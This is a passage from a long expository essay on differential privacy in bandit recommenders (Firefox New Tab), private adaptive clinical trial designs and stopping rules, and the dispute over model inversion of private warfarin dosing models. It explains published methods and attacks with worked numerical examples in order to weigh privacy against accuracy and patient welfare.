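Companies use differential privacy around recommendation systems, but mostly for purposes other than choosing what to recommend. Brave's *Randomized Response for Private Advertising Analytics* describes how the browser scrambles data before sending it, so that Brave can learn which brands interest its users. Columbia University's *efficiently manage privacy on-device for private advertising APIs* describes Big Bird, a research system built into a version of Firefox to manage privacy budgets for measuring whether advertisements work. Private measurement limits what a report on past advertisements reveals, and private training limits what a finished model reveals about its training data, but neither limits what a system's live choices reveal about a person's earlier clicks.

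*Randomized Algorithms for Precise Measurement of Differentially-private, Personalized Recommendations* (Laro, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a design published by Apple that randomises the personalised recommendations themselves, which also makes private measurement more precise. The paper tests it only in offline advertising experiments.

As of early December 2026, no large platform appears to have publicly documented a live bandit recommender with a stated ε for its sequence of choices. The nearest example is the news recommender on the new tab page of Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla lists click counts, impression counts and Thompson sampling priors among the data its recommendation server uses, so the server appears to run a bandit algorithm.

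According to Mozilla's *Control Firefox New Tab personalization*, the browser learns a user's interests on the device from clicks on New Tab stories. It sends a coarse summary with DP noise to the server, which returns matching stories. The feature began in the United States, and Mozilla describes its automatic personalisation as experimental. By December 2025, Mozilla was also using New Tab clicks and impressions "in some regions" to build recommendation models (Mozilla, 2025). In 2026, it marked the project to rank topics by users' interactions as complete in Firefox 150 (Mozilla's *[meta] newtab Inferred personalization*).

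Mozilla's source code shows how the noise works. Suppose the browser rates Anna's interest in health as low, medium or high. It represents "high" as 001, then keeps the 1 with probability p and turns each 0 into a 1 with probability q. The server might receive 011 or 000. For one topic,

ε = ln(p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))).

If p were 0.75 and q were 0.25, ε would be 2.2 for one topic and 17.6 for eight. These probabilities are illustrative. The real ones come from a separate configuration, and Mozilla's description of the feature gives no value for ε.

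Firefox also resembles P2B. It sends reports through Oblivious HTTP, in which a relay sees the user's network address but cannot read the report, and forwards the report to the server without the address, as Mozilla's *Using Oblivious HTTP in Firefox on Glean* explains. The browser shuffles the events in each report and, by default, waits up to five seconds before sending it. Firefox 145 added randomness to the articles named in these reports, according to Mozilla's *Add randomization and event capping to Newtab_ping events*.

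Firefox combines a bandit algorithm with differential privacy. Unlike P2B's shuffler, Oblivious HTTP does not discard rare reports. Mozilla's stated differential privacy guarantee covers the interest summary, but the public documents contain no proof that also covers clicks and later recommendations, so nobody outside Mozilla can calculate how much protection a regular reader gets.

Firefox's code also includes a simpler kind of private bandit algorithm, which uses Thompson sampling to order a user's website shortcuts inside the browser. A ranking that never leaves the device needs no added noise, but it can't be improved with other people's data.

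### Why a platform might decline

The most obvious deterrent is lost engagement, although the loss depends on what the platform wants to hide. Hiding individual clicks can reduce engagement very little on a busy site, as the earlier regret calculations showed. Engagement falls much more if the site hides a visitor's interests from someone who sees the recommendation, because it has to keep making random choices even after identifying the best one.

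*A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* gives figures for this second kind of privacy. In a trial of two versions of a business school's website, 32.4% of visitors clicked on the better version and 29.5% on the other. At ε = 1, the site would have to show the worse version to 27% of visitors indefinitely. In a million visits, it would lose about 7,800 of the 324,000 clicks it would get by always showing the better version. A site with eight products to recommend, as in the paper's simulations with data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, could show its preferred product to only 28% of visitors at the same ε.

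Some of this randomness does not hurt performance. In the website simulations with a constant exploration rate, raising ε too far reduced clicks, because the algorithm explored too little and could settle on the worse version. Lowering ε from such a high value would give the site more clicks and its visitors more privacy. But this justifies only a moderate amount of exploration, and a site can explore less once it has learned enough.

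Repeated visits are a harder problem. The budgeting framework adds up a visitor's privacy losses across all the experiments they appear in. It uses data from 78 experiments at the fashion retailer ASOS, most of which compared two options. If a visitor took part in all of them at ε = 1 each, the total could reach 78. Dividing a total of 1 equally would give each experiment an ε of about 0.013. A site choosing between two options would then show its preferred one 50.3% of the time, which is almost no personalisation.

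Changing tastes make the privacy budget harder to manage because old data become less useful. The framework assumes that each click rate stays fixed during an experiment. The ASOS experiments lasted 43.5 days on average, but a news story may be out of date within a day. At ε = 0.1, a story with a 5% click rate needs thousands of views before the privacy noise falls to the level of the sampling error. A short-lived story or one with a small audience may never get that many views.

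Each new visitor starts with an unused privacy budget, but a regular reader whose interests change has to reveal more data before the recommendations can adapt. The platform must stop learning from that reader, add more noise, or let the total ε grow. Firefox's code can limit click reports per day and per week, but it resets each count at the end of its period and sets no lifetime limit. With a hypothetical ε of 0.5 a week, a reader's total would reach 26 after a year.

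## Private treatment allocation in clinical trials

A news site can overcome privacy noise with thousands of extra visitors, but a clinical trial may have only a few hundred patients. Trials do have the advantage that most patients contribute a single outcome, so their privacy loss doesn't build up over repeated visits. Researchers have designed private methods for finding the best treatment, balancing patients' welfare against precise results, and deciding when to stop.

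### Adaptive allocation and current guidance

Several large trials have used response-adaptive allocation. I-SPY 2, which tested new drugs for breast cancer, was more likely to assign patients to drugs that had worked well against their tumour type. REMAP-CAP, which tested treatments for severe pneumonia, updated its allocation at planned interim analyses.

The main recent international guidance is *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), known as E20, a draft guideline that the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) released for public consultation in June 2025. ICH writes common standards for drug regulators, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues them as its own guidance. According to *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials* (Eglovitch, 2025), the draft defines an adaptive design as one that allows planned changes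 based on data from the trial's own participants. A private allocation rule can fit this definition because researchers can specify its noise in the protocol before the trial starts.

The draft discusses response-adaptive allocation alongside other changes, such as stopping early or dropping a dose. On Biostatistics (2025), a statistics blog, raises several issues about adaptive allocation, including time trends and trial integrity.

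Time trends can create a false difference between treatments. Suppose treatments A and B are equally good, but 40% of the first 100 patients recover and 60% of the next 100, because later patients are less ill. The trial splits the first group equally and, after lucky early results for A, gives A to 80 of the second group. On average, 68 of the 130 patients on A recover (52%), but only 32 of the 70 on B (46%). Comparing patients only with others who joined at the same time removes this error.

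Trial integrity is one of the five principles that the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, lists in its summary of the draft. If doctors notice that most new patients are receiving A, they may guess that A is working better and start to enrol different kinds of patient. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it hides each patient's outcome but not the trends across many patients, which the allocation needs in order to adapt.

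Berry Consultants, a firm that designs adaptive trials, objects that the draft presents adaptive designs as likely to provide less information than conventional ones. The firm wants regulators to compare good adaptive designs with good conventional ones. A private design should likewise be compared with the best ordinary trial of the same size.

### How DP-TT finds the best dose

Jourdan and Azize designed an algorithm called DP-TT, for "Differentially Private Top Two", for trials whose report would reveal the doses, the stopping time and the recommendation. It works as follows:

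1. Give each dose to one patient and record the outcome with Laplace noise.
2. Whenever the number of patients on a dose has doubled, add up the outcomes since the last update, add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, and add the result to that dose's running total. Dividing by the number of patients gives a noisy cure rate.
3. Make the dose with the highest noisy cure rate the leader. Choose as challenger the dose that the results have done least to rule out, with a small penalty for doses that have already had many patients.
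4. Give the leader to about half of the next patients and the challenger to the other half, updating both roles as the noisy rates change.
5. Stop and recommend the leader when the evidence against every other dose passes a threshold.

Suppose 64 patients have received a dose, with a noisy total of 41 recoveries. Of the next 64 patients, 45 recover. At ε = 0.1 the noise has a scale of 10, and suppose the value drawn is −6. The program then adds 39 to the total, which makes the noisy cure rate 80/128, or 62.5%. Each outcome enters only one noisy sum, as in the episode-based UCB rules.

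The program measures the evidence against a rival dose by calculating how likely the results would be if that dose were at least as good as the leading dose. This calculation combines the effects of privacy and chance in the same way as the exact regret formula for yes-or-no rewards.

With five doses, DP-TT soon stops assigning patients to clearly poor ones. But when there are only two treatments, the leader and challenger are always the same pair, so about half the patients receive each treatment throughout the trial. DP-TT then doesn't serve Thompson's original aim of shifting patients towards the better treatment, and the results mainly affect when the trial stops and which treatment it recommends.

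Jourdan and Azize tested DP-TT in simulations with five treatments. In one problem, the best treatment cured 75% of patients and the others 70%. In the other, the cure rates were 95%, 90% (for three treatments) and 50%. They allowed a 1% chance of recommending the wrong treatment, tried values of ε from 0.001 to 125, and ran each algorithm 1,000 times. DP-TT needed fewer patients than the three earlier private algorithms in every comparison. Above an ε of about 0.45, the number of patients it needed no longer depended on ε, but was still about twice that of a similar algorithm without privacy.

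### How many patients the search needs

Jourdan and Azize also proved a lower bound on the average number of patients for any private algorithm that names the best treatment with a set reliability. For two treatments whose cure rates differ by Δ, the bound at small ε is approximately

(2/(Δε)) · ln(1/(3 × permitted error)).

If the treatments cure 70% and 50% of patients and the permitted error is 5%, the short formula gives about 19/ε patients. The trial needs at least about 190 patients on average at ε = 0.1, and 1,900 at ε = 0.01. The formula includes only the effect of privacy, while the full bound also includes chance, which raises the numbers slightly. The last column of the table compares an equal split with giving everyone the better treatment.

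| ε | Patients needed, at least | Of these, on the worse treatment | Recoveries lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.44 or more, or no privacy | 90 | 45 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 216 | 108 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 1,920 | 960 | 192 |

A conventional trial needs about 186 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. The private minimum is only slightly larger than this at ε = 0.1, but about ten times as large at ε = 0.01. At ε = 1, privacy does not raise the minimum.

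The comparison is slightly unfair to the private method. The conventional trial relies on a guess that the difference will be about 20 points, and it has a 20% chance of missing that difference. The bound applies to algorithms that must be right 95% of the time, however close the treatments are. If the cure rates were 52% and 50%, such an algorithm would need about 9,500 patients on average, either without privacy or with an ε of 0.1. A real trial would run out of money first, so it would need a maximum size and a rule for ending without a winner.

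The minimum is also much lower than what DP-TT can guarantee. Jourdan and Azize proved that DP-TT needs less than eight times the minimum, but only in the limit as the permitted error approaches zero. At a 5% error, the stopping threshold in their proof is far stricter than this limit suggests. Suppose the observed cure rates are exactly 70% and 50%, and the noise is always zero. At ε = 0.1, the evidence passes the threshold only once each treatment has had 16,384 patients, or almost 33,000 in all. The simulated trials took only twice as long as non-private ones, which seems too short for this threshold, so they may have used a looser one. Until someone proves that a looser threshold is safe, a trial of ordinary size cannot guarantee both privacy and the permitted error rate.

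DP-TT also assumes that each outcome is known before the next update and that the best dose is the one that works for most patients. Doctors have to consider side effects too, because a higher dose may cure more people but harm some of them.

### Balancing welfare and precision

DP-TT looks for a single best treatment, but patients may respond differently to the same treatment, and researchers usually want to know how large the benefit is. Jiachun Li, Kaining Shi and David Simchi-Levi designed DP-ConSE in *Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design* (2024) and extended it in *Beyond ATE*. It estimates the effect of treatment for each type of patient, such as each genotype, while limiting how many patients receive the worse treatment.

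These two aims conflict. Suppose A cures 70% of patients with a certain genotype and B cures 50%, and many patients have already received A. If 20 patients receive B, the trial loses four recoveries on average, and the estimate of B's cure rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. If 80 patients receive B, the trial loses 16 recoveries on average, but the standard error falls to 5.6 points. Quadrupling the loss halves the standard error, so the loss multiplied by the squared standard error stays the same. The 2024 paper proves a general limit of this kind, beyond which no design can improve one aim without worsening the other.

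The 2024 design divides the trial into two halves. The first half favours the treatment that seems better for each type of patient and counts how often each type appears. The second half runs a randomised comparison for each type, and the frequency of the rarest type determines how long the comparison lasts. The mix of patients may change between weekdays and weekends or between seasons, as long as every type appears often enough in both halves.

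Privacy requires two kinds of randomness. The algorithm protects outcomes by updating its estimated cure rates only at the end of each batch and adding noise to them. It also randomises the length of each batch to protect patients' types, such as their genotypes. Suppose the trial instead updated its rule for a rare genotype after exactly 20 patients with that genotype. If the treatments changed just after Anna joined, an observer who had counted the other 19 would know that she had the genotype. With a random batch length, the change could have come a few patients earlier or later, so the observer could not be certain.

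*Beyond ATE* extends the method to measurements such as age or blood pressure by dividing patients into finer groups as data accumulate. It assumes that similar patients respond similarly and that the mix of patients stays fixed, so it no longer allows for seasonal change. Researchers choose a setting that determines how much welfare to sacrifice for precision. The paper proves that every value of this setting produces a treatment policy with the lowest possible rate of welfare loss after the trial. Welfare after the trial matters because far more people may use a treatment once it is approved than during the trial.

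### When "almost free" is expensive

*Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design* describes privacy as "almost free", and the extension describes the loss from privacy as asymptotically negligible. Both statements apply when a trial is large enough for the privacy noise to be negligible compared with the sampling error.

A small trial may never reach that point, particularly for rare types of patient. Suppose a trial has 400 patients and 10% of them have a certain genotype. Twenty of these receive treatment A, which cures 70%, and twenty receive treatment B, which cures 50%. Without privacy, the estimated difference has a standard error of 15 percentage points. Adding one draw of Laplace noise to each average at ε = 0.5 raises this to 25 points, more than the true difference of 20. With 40,000 patients and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and privacy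 would increase it by less than 1%.

This example favors the private design because DP-ConSE has to hide the patients' types as well as their outcomes, and its estimates also need protection if researchers publish them. The theory also assumes that the difference between treatments stays the same size as the trial grows. Researchers with 400 patients would learn more from simulations of DP-ConSE at that size than from the theorem.

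Combining the rare genotype with similar ones would reduce the noise, but the combined estimate could hide the fact that a treatment helps one group and harms another. A linear model has the same drawback, so the 2024 paper doesn't use one. The noise is therefore largest where the design makes the fewest assumptions about patients.

### Stopping a trial privately

A trial's stopping time can reveal outcomes even when a coin toss decides every treatment. Zhang and colleagues developed a private version of Wald's sequential test, which ends the trial once a running total of evidence crosses a limit. They add noise to the limit at the start and fresh noise to the total at each check. The public learns only whether the trial continues or stops. A long series of decisions to continue reveals little about any one patient, so the privacy loss does not accumulate with each check.

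Zhang and colleagues found that the obvious version of this method, which uses Laplace noise, performs extremely poorly. The earlier example of a drug that cures either 60% or 40% of patients shows why. Each outcome moves the total up or down by 0.41, so changing one outcome changes the total by 0.81. At ε = 1, the standard method then adds fresh noise with a scale of 3.2 to each check, but the limit is only 2.94. Even if the total stayed at zero and the limit had no noise, the fresh noise alone would have a 90% chance of pushing the total over the upper limit within ten checks.

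A higher limit would prevent these false alarms, but the trial would have to be much longer, because each patient raises the total by only 0.08 on average if the drug really cures 60%. Zhang and colleagues instead use Gaussian noise, which produces very large values less often. They prove bounds on the error rates and the average number of patients, and test the method on synthetic data. They state the privacy guarantee in terms of Rényi differential privacy, a variant that can be converted into the (ε, δ) form.

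Jacobsen, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, found how quickly any differentially private test based on e-values can gather evidence. An e-value works like the payout from a £1 bet against the hypothesis that a drug does not work. If that hypothesis is true, the bet pays at most £1 on average, so a payout of £20 is strong enough evidence to reject it at the 5% level. With a running version of the bet, trial researchers can check the evidence after every patient and stop whenever they like.

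Suppose the hypothesis is that the drug cures 40% of patients, while the true rate is 60%. Without privacy, the best bet multiplies the winnings by 1.5 after each recovery and by 0.67 after each failure. At ε = 0.1, the best private bet starts from factors much closer to 1, namely 1.06 and 0.96, so changing one patient's outcome changes the winnings by a factor of only e^0.1. Modest noise can hide this change, but the winnings grow more slowly. Reaching £20 takes about 37 patients without privacy, 160 at ε = 0.1 and 1,500 at ε = 0.01. These figures ignore smaller terms that matter in short trials.

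The growth rate comes from the same formula that governs DP-TT's minimum and the regret of private bandit algorithms with yes-or-no rewards. The amount of data needed and the regret therefore rise in a similar way as ε falls, and a better stopping rule cannot avoid most of the increase. In numerical experiments, Jacobsen and colleagues' test needed less data than DP-SPRT, another recent private version of Wald's test, across a range of problems and privacy levels.

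Jacobsen and colleagues' results cover only a choice between two fully specified hypotheses, such as cure rates of exactly 40% and 60%. A trial usually has to allow for many possible cure rates in both groups, and they suggest extending their results to this case as the natural next step.

### Private analysis of real studies

Researchers have applied differential privacy to data from real medical studies, but to protect the published results rather than the treatment allocation. In *Differentially Private Tests of Fisher's Sharp Null Hypothesis for Binary Outcomes*, Sun and Reiter (2026) applied private tests to ADAPTABLE, a trial that compared two daily doses of aspirin in about 15,000 people with heart disease. The tests assess whether the choice of treatment affected any patient's outcome.

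Adding noise directly to the p-value works badly. In the worst case, changing one patient's outcome changes the p-value, which ranges from 0 to 1, by at least 0.5, so at ε = 1 the noise would have an average magnitude of at least 0.5. Sun and Reiter instead add noise to the number of patients in each group who had the outcome. They then calculate which true counts could have produced the noisy ones, and the p-value each would give.

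In one illustration, 260 of 500 patients in one group and 250 of 500 in the other have the outcome, which gives a p-value of 0.28 without privacy. At ε = 1, the noise changes each count by about one patient on average. At ε = 0.2, it changes each by about five, which is half the difference between the groups, and the range of plausible p-values becomes very wide. If the evidence is unclear, the analyst can withhold a decision and use more of the privacy budget to look at the data again. In a trial as large as ADAPTABLE, an error of five patients per group matters much less.

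Sun and Reiter treat everyone's assigned treatment as public, and their privacy guarantee covers only the outcomes. That is reasonable for a trial with fixed randomisation. In a response-adaptive trial, however, allocations depend on earlier patients' outcomes and can reveal information about them, which adding noise to the final test would not prevent.

Zare, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Recruitment and Sample Allocation in Multi-Site Rare Disease Studies*, used differential privacy with ε = 1.5 in planning Recon4IMD, a European study of inherited metabolic diseases. The project aims to recruit about 1,900 patients at 24 centres, but most diseases would have only 5 to 20 participants, so a hospital's exact patient count could help identify a patient. They withheld the raw counts and the number of samples each laboratory would receive, and used differential privacy to protect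 these figures in the data they released.

In that study, "allocation" means sending blood and urine samples to laboratories, and no patient's treatment depended on the noisy numbers. At ε = 1.5, someone who is 50% confident in a suspicion about one patient can become at most 82% confident after seeing the release, provided that the guarantee covers everything the release reveals about that patient.

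As of early December 2026, no clinical trial appears to have publicly reported using a differentially private rule to allocate treatments. *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare* (Rahimian, Panny and Joshi, 2026) describes practical, large-scale use of differential privacy in healthcare as limited, with the release of Israel's birth registry data as a possible exception. The evidence for private allocation and stopping methods therefore comes from proofs and simulations, and there is no experience of how doctors, patients or ethics committees would react to them.

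### Whether noise is fair to patients

An ethics committee could object that privacy noise might send a patient to a treatment that looks worse in the trial data. Suppose 16 patients have received each of two treatments, with 11 recoveries on A and 8 on B. A private algorithm adds noise to each recovery total and gives the next batch of patients the treatment with the higher result. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a 43% chance of reversing the order, in which case the whole batch receives B. At ε = 1, the chance is 6%.

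Supporters of private allocation can reply that adaptive trials already randomise. Without privacy noise, Thompson sampling with uniform priors would give B to about 15% of the next patients after the same results, and a conventional trial would give it to half. After only 32 patients, B might still be the better treatment. Even at ε = 0.1, the next patient is slightly more likely than in a conventional trial to receive the treatment that looks better.

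This reply is convincing at ε = 1, where the noise changes few decisions. At ε = 0.1, the trial loses most of the benefit that justified adaptive allocation. Privacy noise also has a different purpose from the randomisation in a conventional trial, which helps future patients by finding out which treatment works. The noise protects earlier patients' outcomes and makes the trial's answer less precise, so a patient who accepts the risk from randomisation has not necessarily accepted the risk from privacy noise. The consent form would have to explain both.

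The benefit to those earlier patients depends on what someone could do with the information. Rahimian and colleagues give the example of a trial participant with a heart condition that adds two percentage points to the risk of a stroke costing $30,000. An insurer who discovered the condition would raise the patient's premium by $600. If the insurer saw only the output of an analysis with ε = 1, the patient's participation would raise the premium by at most about $5. Avoiding a $600 loss matters to the patient, but it would be hard for that alone to justify giving someone else a noticeably lower chance of recovery. The case for privacy is stronger if exposure could cost someone a job or reveal a stigmatised illness.

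Noise also affects patients by making trials longer. If the two treatments have cure rates of 70% and 50%, a trial with ε = 0.01 would put at least 960 patients on the worse treatment, compared with at least 45 without privacy. Patients outside the trial would also wait longer for the result. These losses may be larger than those from any single noisy allocation, and they occur even if every patient has an equal chance of receiving each treatment.

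In a trial of two treatments, researchers can avoid using privacy noise to choose anyone's treatment by tossing a fair coin for each patient and adding noise only to the stopping decision and the published results. No one can then infer patients' outcomes from the allocation sequence, and no patient receives a worse treatment to protect someone else's data. Researchers lose the chance to assign more patients to the better treatment as evidence accumulates, but a private adaptive rule could offer little of that benefit with a few hundred patients and an ε of 0.1.

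## The dispute over private warfarin dosing

Doctors cannot choose a dose of warfarin, an anti-clotting drug, at random, because some patients need about ten times as much as others. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues ran the best-known test of differential privacy in a treatment decision on warfarin dosing, in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014). They studied a fixed dosing model, which researchers fit once to the records of past patients. Unlike a bandit algorithm, the model does not change in response to new patients' results.

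### A drug that is hard to dose

Doctors prescribe warfarin to people at risk of dangerous blood clots, such as those with an irregular heartbeat or a replacement heart valve. Too low a dose leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too high a dose can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Warfarin is one of the leading causes of drug-related harm in the United States.

Doctors track warfarin's effect with the international normalised ratio (INR), a standard measure of how long blood takes to clot. The INR is about 1 without treatment, and the target for most patients is between 2 and 3. Patients usually start on a standard dose and visit a clinic many times over the first weeks or months while doctors adjust it. The dose that keeps the INR in range is called the patient's stable dose.

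Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect how much warfarin a person needs. Together with age and height, they account for 54% of the variation in dose. A model that uses these factors could start new patients closer to the right dose.

The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium collected the data for such a model at 21 sites in nine countries. Fredrikson and colleagues removed patients with missing genotypes, then trained the model on 2,644 people and tested it on 853. The dataset is public in de-identified form, so they used it to represent the many similar datasets that hospitals keep private.

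### Running the model backwards

The model takes a patient's genotype and other details and predicts a dose. Fredrikson and colleagues asked whether someone who knows the dose could work out the genotype, an attack they named model inversion. The attacker has the published model, its typical error, and figures on how common each trait is. The attacker also knows the target's stable dose and basic facts such as age, height, weight and race.

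1. Enter the known facts into the model, along with one possible genotype.
2. Compare the predicted dose with the patient's real dose, and calculate how likely an error of that size is.
3. Multiply this likelihood by how common the genotype is.
4. Repeat for the other genotypes and choose the one with the highest result.

If other facts about the patient are missing, the attacker adds up the results over all their possible values.

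Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Anna's stable dose is 18 mg a week and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mg. The VKORC1 marker has three versions.

| Version | Share of patients | Predicted dose for Anna | Probability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 42 mg | 1% |
| A/G | 34% | 31 mg | 24% |
| A/A | 30% | 20 mg | 75% |

A/A was the least likely version at the start, but it is now the attacker's best guess by a wide margin.

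On the real data, always guessing the most common version of VKORC1 was right for 36% of patients, while model inversion was right for up to 58%. A model trained directly on patient records to predict the marker did only about 5 percentage points better than model inversion. For CYP2C9, about 75% of patients have the same variant, and neither model inversion nor the directly trained model did better than always guessing that variant.

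The attack was about 3 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for the 853 others. This small difference persisted when the researchers divided the patients in other ways. About 19 of the 22 points therefore applied equally to people whose records were not used to train the model.

### What the noise did

Fredrikson and colleagues then made the model private in two ways. The first, called the functional mechanism, adds noise to the formula that the regression minimises to find the best weights. The second generates artificial records from a noisy table of patient counts and fits an ordinary regression to them. For each method, they built 100 private models at each of five values of ε, from 0.25 to 100.

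With the functional mechanism at ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only 5 percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common version, and it was no more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. At ε = 20, it worked almost as well as on the original model. The artificial records leaked more about VKORC1 at every ε, and the attack on them reached about 63% accuracy. The same ε therefore gave different levels of protection against model inversion, depending on how badly the noise had damaged the link between gene and dose.

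To find out what this damage could do to patients, the researchers simulated a clinical trial, copying the design of a real one called CoumaGen. They drew patients from the group of 853 and followed each for 90 simulated days under three starting rules:

- a standard dose of 10 mg a day
- twice the daily dose predicted by the ordinary genetic model
- twice the daily dose predicted by a private genetic model.

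The starting rule set the dose for the first two days. A clinic protocol then adjusted it according to the patient's INR, although the genetic prediction still influenced the dose until day 7. A mathematical model of the body calculated the INR from the doses and the patient's genes. The researchers then used published figures to convert the INR into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

At ε of 5 or less, patients who started on a private model's dose were up to 1.26 times as likely to die or suffer other serious harm as patients who started on 10 mg. The private models reduced risk only at ε of 20 or more, where they gave almost no protection against the attack. "We couldn't strike a balance," Fredrikson says in the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*.

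The figure of 1.26 is a relative risk, so if 10 in 1,000 patients died after starting on the standard dose, it would mean about 13 deaths in 1,000. That would be a surprising amount of harm from a bad starting dose, given that the clinic began correcting it within days.

But a hospital would have no reason to use a private model that did worse than giving everybody 10 mg, which also reveals nothing about anyone's genes. The realistic loss from strong privacy is therefore the benefit of genetic dosing, and that benefit was uncertain in 2014. Fredrikson and colleagues note that randomised trials had not yet confirmed it. Their simulation may favour genetic dosing, because the simulated patients respond to the two genes exactly as the mathematical model assumes.

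Some of the harm might also be avoidable if doctors restricted starting doses to a narrower range. The simulation allowed any dose from 0 to 15 mg a day, so noise could leave a patient with almost no warfarin or far too much. The restriction would not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it is post-processing, as long as doctors chose the range without looking at the private records.

### A better private model is easier to invert

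Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, showed that much of the damage came from the functional mechanism rather than from differential privacy itself. They fitted a regression to the same data with a penalty on large weights, then added noise to the finished weights. The penalty limits how far one patient's record can move the weights, so less noise is needed to hide that record.

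They report accurate models even at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.2, the mean squared error in the dose was 1.82, compared with 22.57 for the functional mechanism, so the typical error was about 3.5 times smaller. In the simulated trials, the new models led to much lower risks of death, bleeding and stroke than the functional mechanism.

The figure of 1.82 comes from an idealised version that chose its settings by looking at the private data, a step the privacy guarantee does not cover. A version with settings fixed in advance was almost as accurate, but that accuracy is hard to reconcile with the published formulas. With about 3,000 patients, 14 features and ε = 0.1, the formulas give a noise vector with an average length of 4.3, while the weight vector can have a length of at most 1. Noise that large should overwhelm the weights. The experiments may have used less noise than the formulas require, so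 someone should repeat them before a hospital relies on ε = 0.1.

The more accurate models were also easier to invert. At ε = 0.2, the attack identified the VKORC1 marker for 45% of patients with the idealised version and 35% with the functional mechanism, which is no better than guessing the most common version of the marker. When Wu and colleagues increased the share of the training data they used from 10% to 90% at ε = 0.5, the mean squared error fell from 5.05 to 2.9 and the attack's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%.

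This happens because the doctor and the attacker both rely on the link between genotype and dose. If patients with A/A need less warfarin, an accurate model must predict lower doses for them, and anyone who knows that a patient takes a low dose can then suspect A/A. Wu and colleagues generalize the argument: if the best possible model is vulnerable to inversion, and models become easier to invert as they approach it, then any improvement in private learning eventually helps the attacker.

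### Inference about a population

Wu and colleagues measured the attack only on patients whose records were not in the training data. Differential privacy protects only the records used in training, so it did not apply to these patients. Supporters of differential privacy therefore deny that the attack is a privacy breach.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, made this case in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*. The *CS208 Spring 2022 Annotated Bibliography* for a Harvard course (Honaker, Vadhan and Zhang, 2022) lists the post as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) summarise the argument as the view that statistical inference is just "science" and not a privacy threat. On this view, the link between VKORC1 and dose is a medical fact about people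 in general, like the link between smoking and cancer. Anna could not have avoided the attack by refusing to take part in the study.

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) applied the same reasoning to the US census. Critics had shown that differentially private census data could be used to predict people's ethnicity from their surnames and addresses as accurately as the older data. The paper's reply was that such a prediction describes a relationship in the population, not the individual, and that it changes if the person moves house. This last point is weaker for warfarin, because the stable dose depends directly on genotype, which a patient cannot change.

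Fredrikson and Somesh Jha, two of the researchers behind the warfarin study, later adopted a measure of risk that largely reflects McSherry's distinction. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), which they co-wrote, defines an attacker's advantage as the attacker's accuracy on people in the training data minus the accuracy on the general population. It argues that the older comparison, with an attacker who lacks the model, does not isolate the risk to people in the training data. By the new measure, the advantage on VKORC1 is about 3 points instead of 22.

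Yeom and colleagues also explain why the advantage can be so small. Suppose a trait has two equally common values, and the model's predicted doses for them differ by τ. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the attacker is right with probability

Φ(τ / (2σ)).

Taking part in the study affects the attacker's accuracy only if the model has overfitted, so that σ is smaller for people in the training data than for everyone else. If τ is 10 mg a week, and σ is 8 mg for people in the data and 8.5 mg for everyone else, the attacker is right for about 73% of the first group and 72% of the second. Both figures are far above the 50% expected from random guessing, but taking part raises the attacker's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

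Differential privacy limits this difference. Under pure DP, the advantage is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 5 points at ε = 0.1 and 46 points at ε = 1. The average advantage against the ordinary warfarin model was only 3 points, so differential privacy had little to remove for most patients. A few patients can be at much greater risk even when the average is low, as Knolle and colleagues found with medical images, and the warfarin study did not measure the advantage for each patient.

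### Whether patients should care

A patient might reasonably reply that if an insurer learns her genotype, it makes no difference to her whether the insurer used her record or other people's. Jayaraman and Evans make this point and add that the use of other people's records is in one way worse, because a person cannot prevent it by withholding data. Wu and colleagues leave open what their results mean for privacy, but they report anecdotal evidence that some medical professionals worry about model inversion.

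Calling this "science" also assumes that the relationship is already public. Jayaraman and Evans tested what happens when it is not. Their attacker looked for Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records and chose the 100 most likely candidates. With 5,000 similar records to learn from, the attacker was right about 62% of the candidates without using the hospital's model and 64% with full access to its inner workings. With only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 50%. When the researchers retrained the model with ε = 1 and δ = 1 in 100,000, their best attack using 50 records was still right about 52% of the candidates.

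A poorly informed attacker had therefore learned something new about the population from the model, and differential privacy did not prevent it. The attack also worked about equally well on people outside the training data, as one would expect from McSherry's argument.

The relationship between genes and warfarin dose was already public by 2014. More than 50 papers had proposed dosing algorithms based on genes, and anyone could download the consortium's data and train a model to predict VKORC1 directly, so another published dosing model gave an attacker very little new information. A model for a new drug, fitted to data that only one company holds, might reveal much more.

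It is also unclear how much the guess itself could harm a patient. The attacker must already know Anna's warfarin dose, and taking warfarin at all suggests that she has a heart or clotting problem. An insurer would probably care more about that than about a 58% guess at a marker that mainly affects her response to the drug. The attack would matter more if a dose revealed a gene linked to a serious disease.

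McSherry is right about what differential privacy guarantees, but Fredrikson and colleagues point out that others had proposed it to protect patients' diseases and other personal traits. A hospital that adopted it to keep genotypes secret would be disappointed. At ε = 1, the functional mechanism hid them only by making the model too inaccurate to use. To have both an accurate model and secret genotypes, a hospital has to limit who can see the model or the patients' doses.

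### Warfarin as a test for bandit algorithms

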